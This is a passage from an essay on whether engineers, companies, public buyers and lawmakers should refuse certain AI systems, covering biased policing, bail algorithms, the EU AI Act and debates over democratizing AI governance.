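That is a good objection to how the subcontractor collected the data, but the same improvement would be much harder to criticize if a company explained the project honestly, paid people properly and let them refuse. Zimmermann allows for this by saying that police should not use the tools "unless we find a better way to optimize" them and make policing more equitable. Zimmermann does not say that Google supplied the improved software to any police force, and face data has other uses, such as unlocking phones.

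Even if developers made the software equally accurate for everyone, police could still make more mistakes about some groups than others. If their database consists of arrest photos from the two districts, it contains 60 faces from North and 30 from South. Each face is equally likely to produce a false match, so two-thirds of the false matches will be with people from North.

Now suppose the software never makes a mistake and, wherever police install cameras, identifies half of the offenders who would otherwise have escaped. If police install cameras only in North, arrests there rise from 60 to 80 while arrests in South stay at 30. Every new arrest is correct, but the gap grows from 30 to 50. If they install cameras in both districts, arrests rise to 80 in North and 65 in South, and the gap shrinks to 15.

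Better accuracy can therefore make policing more or less equal, depending on where police use the system. North's residents also suffer from its crime, and some would want the cameras. Unequal policing is a strong reason to reject a system installed mainly in neighborhoods police already watch closely, but a much weaker reason to reject one installed evenly across neighborhoods. Someone who rejected the evenly installed system would need a further reason, such as the loss of privacy from constant surveillance or the harshness of the punishments that follow arrest.

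### Judges make mistakes too

Refusing an algorithm leaves the decision to people, who may do worse. Zimmermann acknowledges that human decision-makers are highly biased and that institutions turned to automation for this reason. Bail is a good test of how much harm refusal can do. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants whom New York City judges had to decide whether to release before trial between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. It predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law let judges consider. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest,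 and 56% of those released missed a court date.

Nobody knew what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers first estimated this from similar defendants whom judges had released. They also compared stricter and more lenient judges, to whom courts assigned cases more or less at random. The additional people whom strict judges jailed came from every level of risk. If those judges were simply more careful, they should have jailed the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges released.

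In a simulation, the model could have cut missed court appearances by about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed 42% fewer people (154 instead of 264 per 1,000 defendants) with the same number of missed appearances. When the researchers assumed that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, a little under half of that reduction remained.

At the same overall release rate, Black and Hispanic people would have made up a slightly larger share of those in jail under the unconstrained model than under the judges (90.1% against 88.9%). But the researchers could prevent any increase with almost no loss in performance, and could reduce the share while still lowering the number of missed court appearances.

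These results are a serious problem for anyone who rejects all bail algorithms. A stay in a New York jail averaged about two months, and time in jail can lead to a conviction or make it harder to find work later. If the simulation is roughly right, rejecting the model would mean jailing many people unnecessarily. The model also avoids the worst flaw of the arrest example, because courts record missed appearances regardless of where police patrol. But its inputs include criminal records, which depend partly on patrols.

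Later research also suggests that judges do make mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than random. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behavior, Courthouse News reports.

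But a simulation in which judges follow the model doesn't show what will happen in a courtroom. In 2011, Kentucky became one of the first states to require risk assessments before trial, according to The Intercept (2020). Stanford Rewired's *Encoded Bias* reports that releases there rose slightly, but that the increase disappeared as judges used their discretion more. It also cites a 2019 study that found judges used this discretion to set cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

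Barabas, who researches technology and criminal justice, took a different lesson from such problems. In 2016 they were on a team that wanted to build a platform for checking bail tools for errors and bias, in the hope that judges would release more people. The team invited community organizers to help design it, but the organizers refused. They argued that the main problem was a punitive courtroom culture, while the tools assessed only the danger that defendants supposedly posed. The team dropped its plan and instead used court data to build a model that estimated the risk that a particular judge would unlawfully jail someone before trial.

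Barabas warns against "optimizing harmful systems", because improvements can make an unjust institution look more legitimate and help it grow. The team still used prediction, but it refused one purpose and chose another, much as Zimmermann recommends. The new model was also limited, because scoring judges helps defendants only if someone with authority over the judges acts on the scores.

Kleinberg and colleagues agree with Barabas that judges jail the wrong people, but they propose helping judges predict better, while Barabas wants to hold judges to account. The bail study strongly supports better prediction in principle, but Kentucky's experience is a reason to doubt that it will work without accountability. Both approaches are compatible with a simpler reform, such as a law requiring judges to release most people charged with minor offenses.

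The argument of *Proceed with Caution* also applies here. Someone who misses court because they have no childcare may have the same risk score as someone who flees the city, though the parent might only need a different hearing time. Ranking defendants for jail won't identify that option, but a judge who considers only jail or release will miss it too.

### How long is temporary?

Refusing to build an AI system can mean losing its benefits. Zimmermann replies that the refusal need last only until society is more just, and that "we're not there yet". This makes the position less extreme, but gives a police department or court little idea of when it may start using such a system.

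A ban might end almost immediately if "more just" means any small improvement, but it would be permanent in practice if "more just" means that structural injustice has to disappear. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach grant that unjust background structures are "ubiquitous" and may shape all of today's decisions. They can still recommend caution everywhere, because people can act while being cautious, but a ban justified on the same grounds would rule out almost every algorithm that makes decisions about people.

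The 2020 moratoria, at least as Zimmermann reports them, had a clearer condition for ending, because people can see whether a law has passed. But a weak law would satisfy that condition without making policing fairer. Residents of the cities that reversed their bans face a similar problem, because without a stated condition they can't tell whether policing has improved enough to justify the change or officials have lost patience.

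A usable limit would have to specify the injustice that makes the tool harmful and a way to measure it without the tool's own data. The police in North and South might agree not to use risk scores until surveys show that an offender is about equally likely to be arrested in either district, and they could set a date to check. Once they met that condition, arrests would reflect offending and the scores would be more accurate too. The mortgage case is harder because the model is already accurate, and the condition would have to concern things like childcare and housing, which a lender can't change alone.

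Any such limit should also take account of who is harmed by the delay. For bail, a court could use an algorithm only to recommend release, never detention. Defendants whom judges wrongly consider risky would benefit immediately, and a biased score could not send anyone to jail by itself. The court would lose some of the benefit shown in the New York simulation, because most of the reduction in missed appearances came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released. It would also have to watch for judges who treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to detain.

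## Who must refrain, and who decides

A court that lets an algorithm recommend release but never detention is choosing not to use part of the software. The company that sold the software and the engineers who wrote it could each have withheld that part too. Engineers and companies can decline to build a system, public bodies can decline to buy it, and lawmakers can forbid its use.

### Engineers and the companies they work for

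In the Princeton Engineering interview, Zimmermann says that many developers don't feel able to "pump the brakes" when their company decides to build or deploy a tool. Zimmermann wants employees to be free to object without fear of punishment, and thinks this freedom is under threat. Their example is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until late 2020. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

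A company can usually replace one engineer who refuses to build a system, but it would struggle to replace a whole profession. Prospect reports that in 2020 the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing spaces for executions or prolonged solitary confinement. Raphael Sperry started the campaign for the ban in 2003. He and his colleagues argued that a prison's design hardly matters if the people inside should not be there. Zimmermann makes much the same point about optimizing software for unjust institutions. But the architects' campaign took 17 years, and a similar one would be harder for programmers, because they don't need a license and many never join a professional body.

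Zimmermann expects little from companies acting alone. In a 2025 interview with PBS Wisconsin, they say that corporations have no incentive to look after civic interests, and that a few firms dominate the market so thoroughly that neither competition nor regulation restrains them much. Zimmermann also thinks that tech leaders used to simply ask officials to leave them alone, and now work with officials to get the minimal rules they want. Many companies have published ethical principles, but the philosopher Ting-an Lin notes in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* that these tend to be abstract and voluntary, so the public can't hold anyone to them.

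Companies sometimes refuse, as Amazon and IBM did with police facial recognition, but they have a commercial reason to want regulation. A company that refuses alone may lose sales to competitors, while a law would bind them all.

### Public buyers and lawmakers

A public body can refuse a system by not buying it. In *How to really democratize AI*, a 2025 essay for the German journalism center Publix, Zimmermann discusses police software from the American company Palantir. Several German states use it under bland names that obscure its origin, such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria. Zimmermann thinks citizens have had too little chance to debate whether they want a foreign company inside their security infrastructure, or whether there are alternatives. Zimmermann wants journalists and activists to expose such deals and push for public input before officials sign them.

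San Francisco's 2019 ordinance on surveillance technology goes in this direction. According to Lin, it says the city should decide whether to fund, acquire or use such technology only after "meaningful public input". If police forces are a tool's only likely customers, developers would also lose their reason to build it if enough cities refused it.

Lawmakers can go further and forbid a use everywhere. According to Zimmermann, officials owe this kind of protection to everyone they govern, including people who disagree with their policies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans several practices outright, and those bans took effect in February 2025. They cover some of the systems that Zimmermann criticizes but not others:

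| System | Status in the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Beauty-scoring app | Not banned as such |
| Wristband that infers its owner's emotions from their voice | Allowed in private life. Inferring emotions at work or in education is banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Software that infers a person's race or sexual orientation from their face | Banned, with an exception for some law enforcement work |
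| Software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime | Banned if it relies solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people |
| Software that calculates students' grades | Allowed, but classed as high-risk |

The Act's rules on emotion recognition depend on the setting, so an employer is barred from using software that a consumer may use. But its ban on inferring sexual orientation mostly concerns the software's purpose. Both of Zimmermann's grounds for refusal therefore have some counterpart in the law.

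However, the bans apply to selling a system, putting it into service or using it, not to research and development before a product reaches the market. A laboratory could train a model to guess sexual orientation without breaking these rules, although data protection law might still stop it. In Zimmermann's terms, the Act requires non-deployment, while their 2021 essay argues that people should not design some systems in the first place.

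Proposals in 2026 to pause or ban AI based on capability would stop a sufficiently powerful model even if its makers wanted it only for medical research, but would not cover a crude beauty scorer. An objection to a system's purpose, by contrast, applies no matter how weak the system is, and does not count against a model merely for being powerful.

### Do citizens know enough to judge?

Zimmermann argues that voters can make decisions about AI even though few of them understand the technology. Zimmermann calls the belief that AI is too complex for ordinary citizens to judge "AI exceptionalism", and says in the Princeton Engineering interview that democracies already decide on complicated environmental and medical policies. Voters consult experts about the facts, then make value judgments about what they want. They can do the same for AI, for instance by asking whether a slower human decision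 would be more just than an automated one.

This reply works best for questions about a system's purpose. People can oppose an alarm that picks out Uyghurs without understanding neural networks. The bail algorithm is harder to judge, because whether to use it depends partly on how many people it would keep out of jail. A voter who got that number badly wrong might reject a system that served their own values. Experts can estimate the number, but Kentucky's experience suggests they can be wrong about what judges will do with the software.

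One way to close the gap is a deliberative mini-public, in which randomly selected people learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Lin gives several examples. In 2019 Britain's National Institute for Health Research convened two citizens' juries on how to trade off an AI system's accuracy against how well people can explain its decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, held a Citizens' Biometrics Council in 2020 to explore attitudes to technologies such as facial recognition. Meta began running forums on the metaverse and generative AI in late 2022.

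Lin finds these juries promising, since research suggests that moderated discussion can reduce both individual bias and the influence of powerful participants. But someone has to choose the questions, and governments and companies may follow the answers only when it suits them. The choice of questions matters for refusal because a jury asked to discuss accuracy and explainability starts from the assumption that there will be a system, and may never ask whether there should be one.

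### *Democratizing AI*

*Democratizing AI* (Manchester University Press, 2026) develops Zimmermann's answer to who should decide. The book consists of a long essay by Zimmermann, six responses by other scholars and a reply. According to the publisher's description, deploying AI is a political act. A small elite makes the decisions while society as a whole bears the risks, an imbalance Zimmermann calls a "democratic legitimacy deficit".

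A decision is legitimate in this sense if the people who make it have the right to do so, even if others dislike the result. Zimmermann told PBS Wisconsin that in a democracy, we normally expect everyone whose interests a decision affects to have a say in it. AI companies instead release products before the people affected have had a say. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, for example, schools and employers had to work out what to do about it. In L&S Magazine's *Just One Byte* (2023), Zimmermann describes the democratic problem of a very small group being able to "unilaterally make deployment decisions" and leave citizens and governments to catch up.

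Giving everyone access to a chatbot does not solve this problem. In the re:publica talk *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, Zimmermann (2026) said that being able to use generative AI doesn't give us control over it. Companies often use "democratizing" to mean only wider access. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". When vague talk of democratizing shields a company's practices from scrutiny, Lin calls it "democracy washing".

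The publisher's description calls Zimmermann's position "risk-sensitive moderate proceduralism". Proceduralists judge a political decision mainly by how people reached it. A moderate proceduralist presumably also cares about the results, and "risk-sensitive" suggests that the public has a stronger claim to decide when the danger is greater. On this reading, a company could redesign a photo filter by itself but would need some kind of public approval to supply facial recognition to the police.

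Zimmermann's "playbook" for reducing the deficit combines regulation from above with civic participation from below. It would give more power to "informed sub-constituencies", presumably smaller groups of citizens who have learned about a particular issue. It would also strengthen tech workers' unions, which could help engineers who now feel unable to stop a project. Zimmermann also proposes that the public own open-source AI. The public would then build AI as well as regulate it, and could still build bad systems.

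According to the bookseller Kinokuniya, the playbook in Zimmermann's book is meant to reclaim "agenda-setting power", the power to decide which questions come up for decision. If a city council can only choose between two suppliers of facial recognition, its vote gives the public some control over price and quality but no way to refuse both.

In the six responses, Chiara Cordelli writes about "collective disempowerment", and Ritwik Agrawal and Thomas Christiano about representative democracy and the harms of AI. Allison Stanger discusses how to renovate democracy, Regina Kreide how AI language systems are changing public debate, and Mathias Risse the different ways philosophers can make sense of AI. Nadia Urbinati discusses the proposal to democratize agenda-setting. Her title, "After the revolution?", seems to allude to a 1970 book by the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought people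 could reasonably leave some decisions to experts, or skip a meeting that wasn't worth their time.

According to the publisher, Zimmermann's reply defends proceduralism but acknowledges that broader structural reform is needed. The book also treats capitalism, inequality and democratic fatigue as deeper challenges. The concession is significant because if citizens are too tired or too poor to take part, new opportunities to participate will mostly go to people who already have time and influence.

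### Himmelreich's case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He has five objections. The call rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy. It is redundant, since existing institutions already govern much of what AI does. Participation uses up resources, which can cause injustice. It can also be morally shortsighted, because the public overlooks some problems and creates others. Finally, participation is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate the call.

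Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic than add more participation. For example, if a hospital wants to use software to choose patients for extra care, health regulators may already have the power to inspect it. A series of public meetings would cost money and attract people with free evenings, but not the patients who are too ill to attend and have the most at stake.

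Lin replies that Himmelreich's argument covers only one way of democratizing AI. Himmelreich relies mainly on views of democracy as competitive elections or as a fair way of adding up votes, but a citizens' jury also changes what people know and how they reason. Lin concedes that majority rule can shut out marginalized groups, and that research on the United States suggests elected officials often respond to industry and the rich. The two disagree less than Himmelreich's title implies, because better public agencies would count as one of Lin's forms of democratic governance.

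In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend democratizing AI more broadly. They identify eight "democratization traps", which are arguments against democratizing AI that look plausible but rest on misconceptions. They also separate the dispute over what "democratization" means from the dispute over whether it is desirable, which people often confuse. They accept that democratization may have real drawbacks, so they conclude only that critics should not dismiss it too soon. The time participation takes seems to be one such drawback, since a better definition would not reduce it.

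In the Publix essay, Zimmermann answers the worry that democracies often make bad decisions because voters fall for misinformation, ignore experts and change their minds abruptly. Zimmermann grants that these problems are serious but thinks that control by corporate boards is worse. Zimmermann argues that apparent failures of democracy are often failures of the institutions around it, such as newsrooms that can't afford to investigate, and would repair those institutions rather than give up on democratic control. That is a good answer to someone who would leave AI to the companies, but Himmelreich's alternative is accountable public agencies, and it is harder to show that democratic control is better than those.

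Another objection is that democratic control is impossible. *AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that people might be able to control small, specialized systems collectively, but calls the idea "illusory" for large language models, because designing and producing one takes so much expertise, organization and energy that only a powerful central body can do it. The paper compares these models to nuclear power. Zimmermann fears that this sort of fatalism is self-fulfilling, because power will stay where it is if the public does nothing.

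The nuclear comparison supports Zimmermann's argument. In 1978 Austrians voted by a narrow majority not to start up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it never went into operation. The public needs far less technical skill to reject a system than to build or run one, so this part of democratic control is more realistic than *AI Narrative Breakdown* suggests. But an AI model is easier to copy and move abroad than a power plant, so a refusal is harder to enforce.

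### What if the public votes for it?

Suppose a city has ten districts of equal size, and nine of them vote to install police cameras only in the tenth. Everyone's vote counts equally, but the result places the whole burden on a minority. If police already patrol the tenth district more heavily, the cameras are also the kind of system that Zimmermann argues we should refuse in unjust settings.

A strict proceduralist would have to accept the vote. A moderate one could say that no majority may impose certain results, such as a law that makes one district's rights less secure than everyone else's. The principle that people affected by a decision should have a say also supports giving the tenth district more than a tenth of the influence, because its residents would live under the cameras. But neither answer helps if most of those residents also vote for the cameras, perhaps because they are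 tired of burglaries.

In that case it makes sense to separate legitimacy from justice. The city may have the right to install the cameras even if doing so is a mistake, just as legislatures often have the right to pass laws that are unjust. Zimmermann's objections to bad AI can then serve as advice to voters, while the argument for democratic control concerns who has the right to decide. Opponents could still campaign for another vote or challenge the cameras in court.

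An engineer could also refuse to work on the cameras without overruling anyone, since the city could hire someone else. If only two companies could supply the system and both refused, though, they would be vetoing a public decision, which is the sort of private power that Zimmermann wants to reduce. A company's refusal usually does less damage to democracy than a hasty release, because the public can still choose the system later. But if companies alone decide what a city may have, the public lacks control, even when the companies decide well.

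### If a rival builds it anyway

People who want to build a system often say that someone else will if they don't, and for a single company this can be true. If three firms sell facial recognition and one stops, a police department can buy from the other two. This is a reason to make demands of buyers and lawmakers too, because all three firms lose the sale if the department refuses to buy. But the presence of other sellers does not show that the first firm should have stayed in the market, since an architect can decline to design an execution chamber while knowing that someone else will.

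Applied to countries, the objection is that they are in an "arms race". In the Publix essay, Zimmermann says that many people let big tech companies decide alone because only they seem to have the knowledge, money and speed to beat undemocratic rivals. The companies also say they are aligned with democratic values because they operate in democracies. Zimmermann finds this implausible. A company can be based in a democracy without giving the country's citizens any control over what it does.

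Zimmermann also questions whether countries need to join the AI race at all. In the EU, the fear of falling behind leads to short-sighted efforts to build local versions of OpenAI or Google, as if there were no other option. Zimmermann wants officials to ask whether trying to catch up just lets other powers set the direction of innovation.

This answer is convincing for most of the systems that Zimmermann criticizes. If another government builds software to find gay people, a democracy gains nothing by building its own. The same goes for beauty scores, and largely for risk scores in courts, because one country's courts do not compete with another's. The race is harder to dismiss for general models and for military or cyber tools, where a rival's lead could endanger a country. A government that stayed out would need some other protection, such as better defenses or an agreement that its rivals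 would also keep. Zimmermann's proposal to scrutinize the logic of the race is a reasonable start, but it leaves open what a defense ministry should do if the danger proves real.
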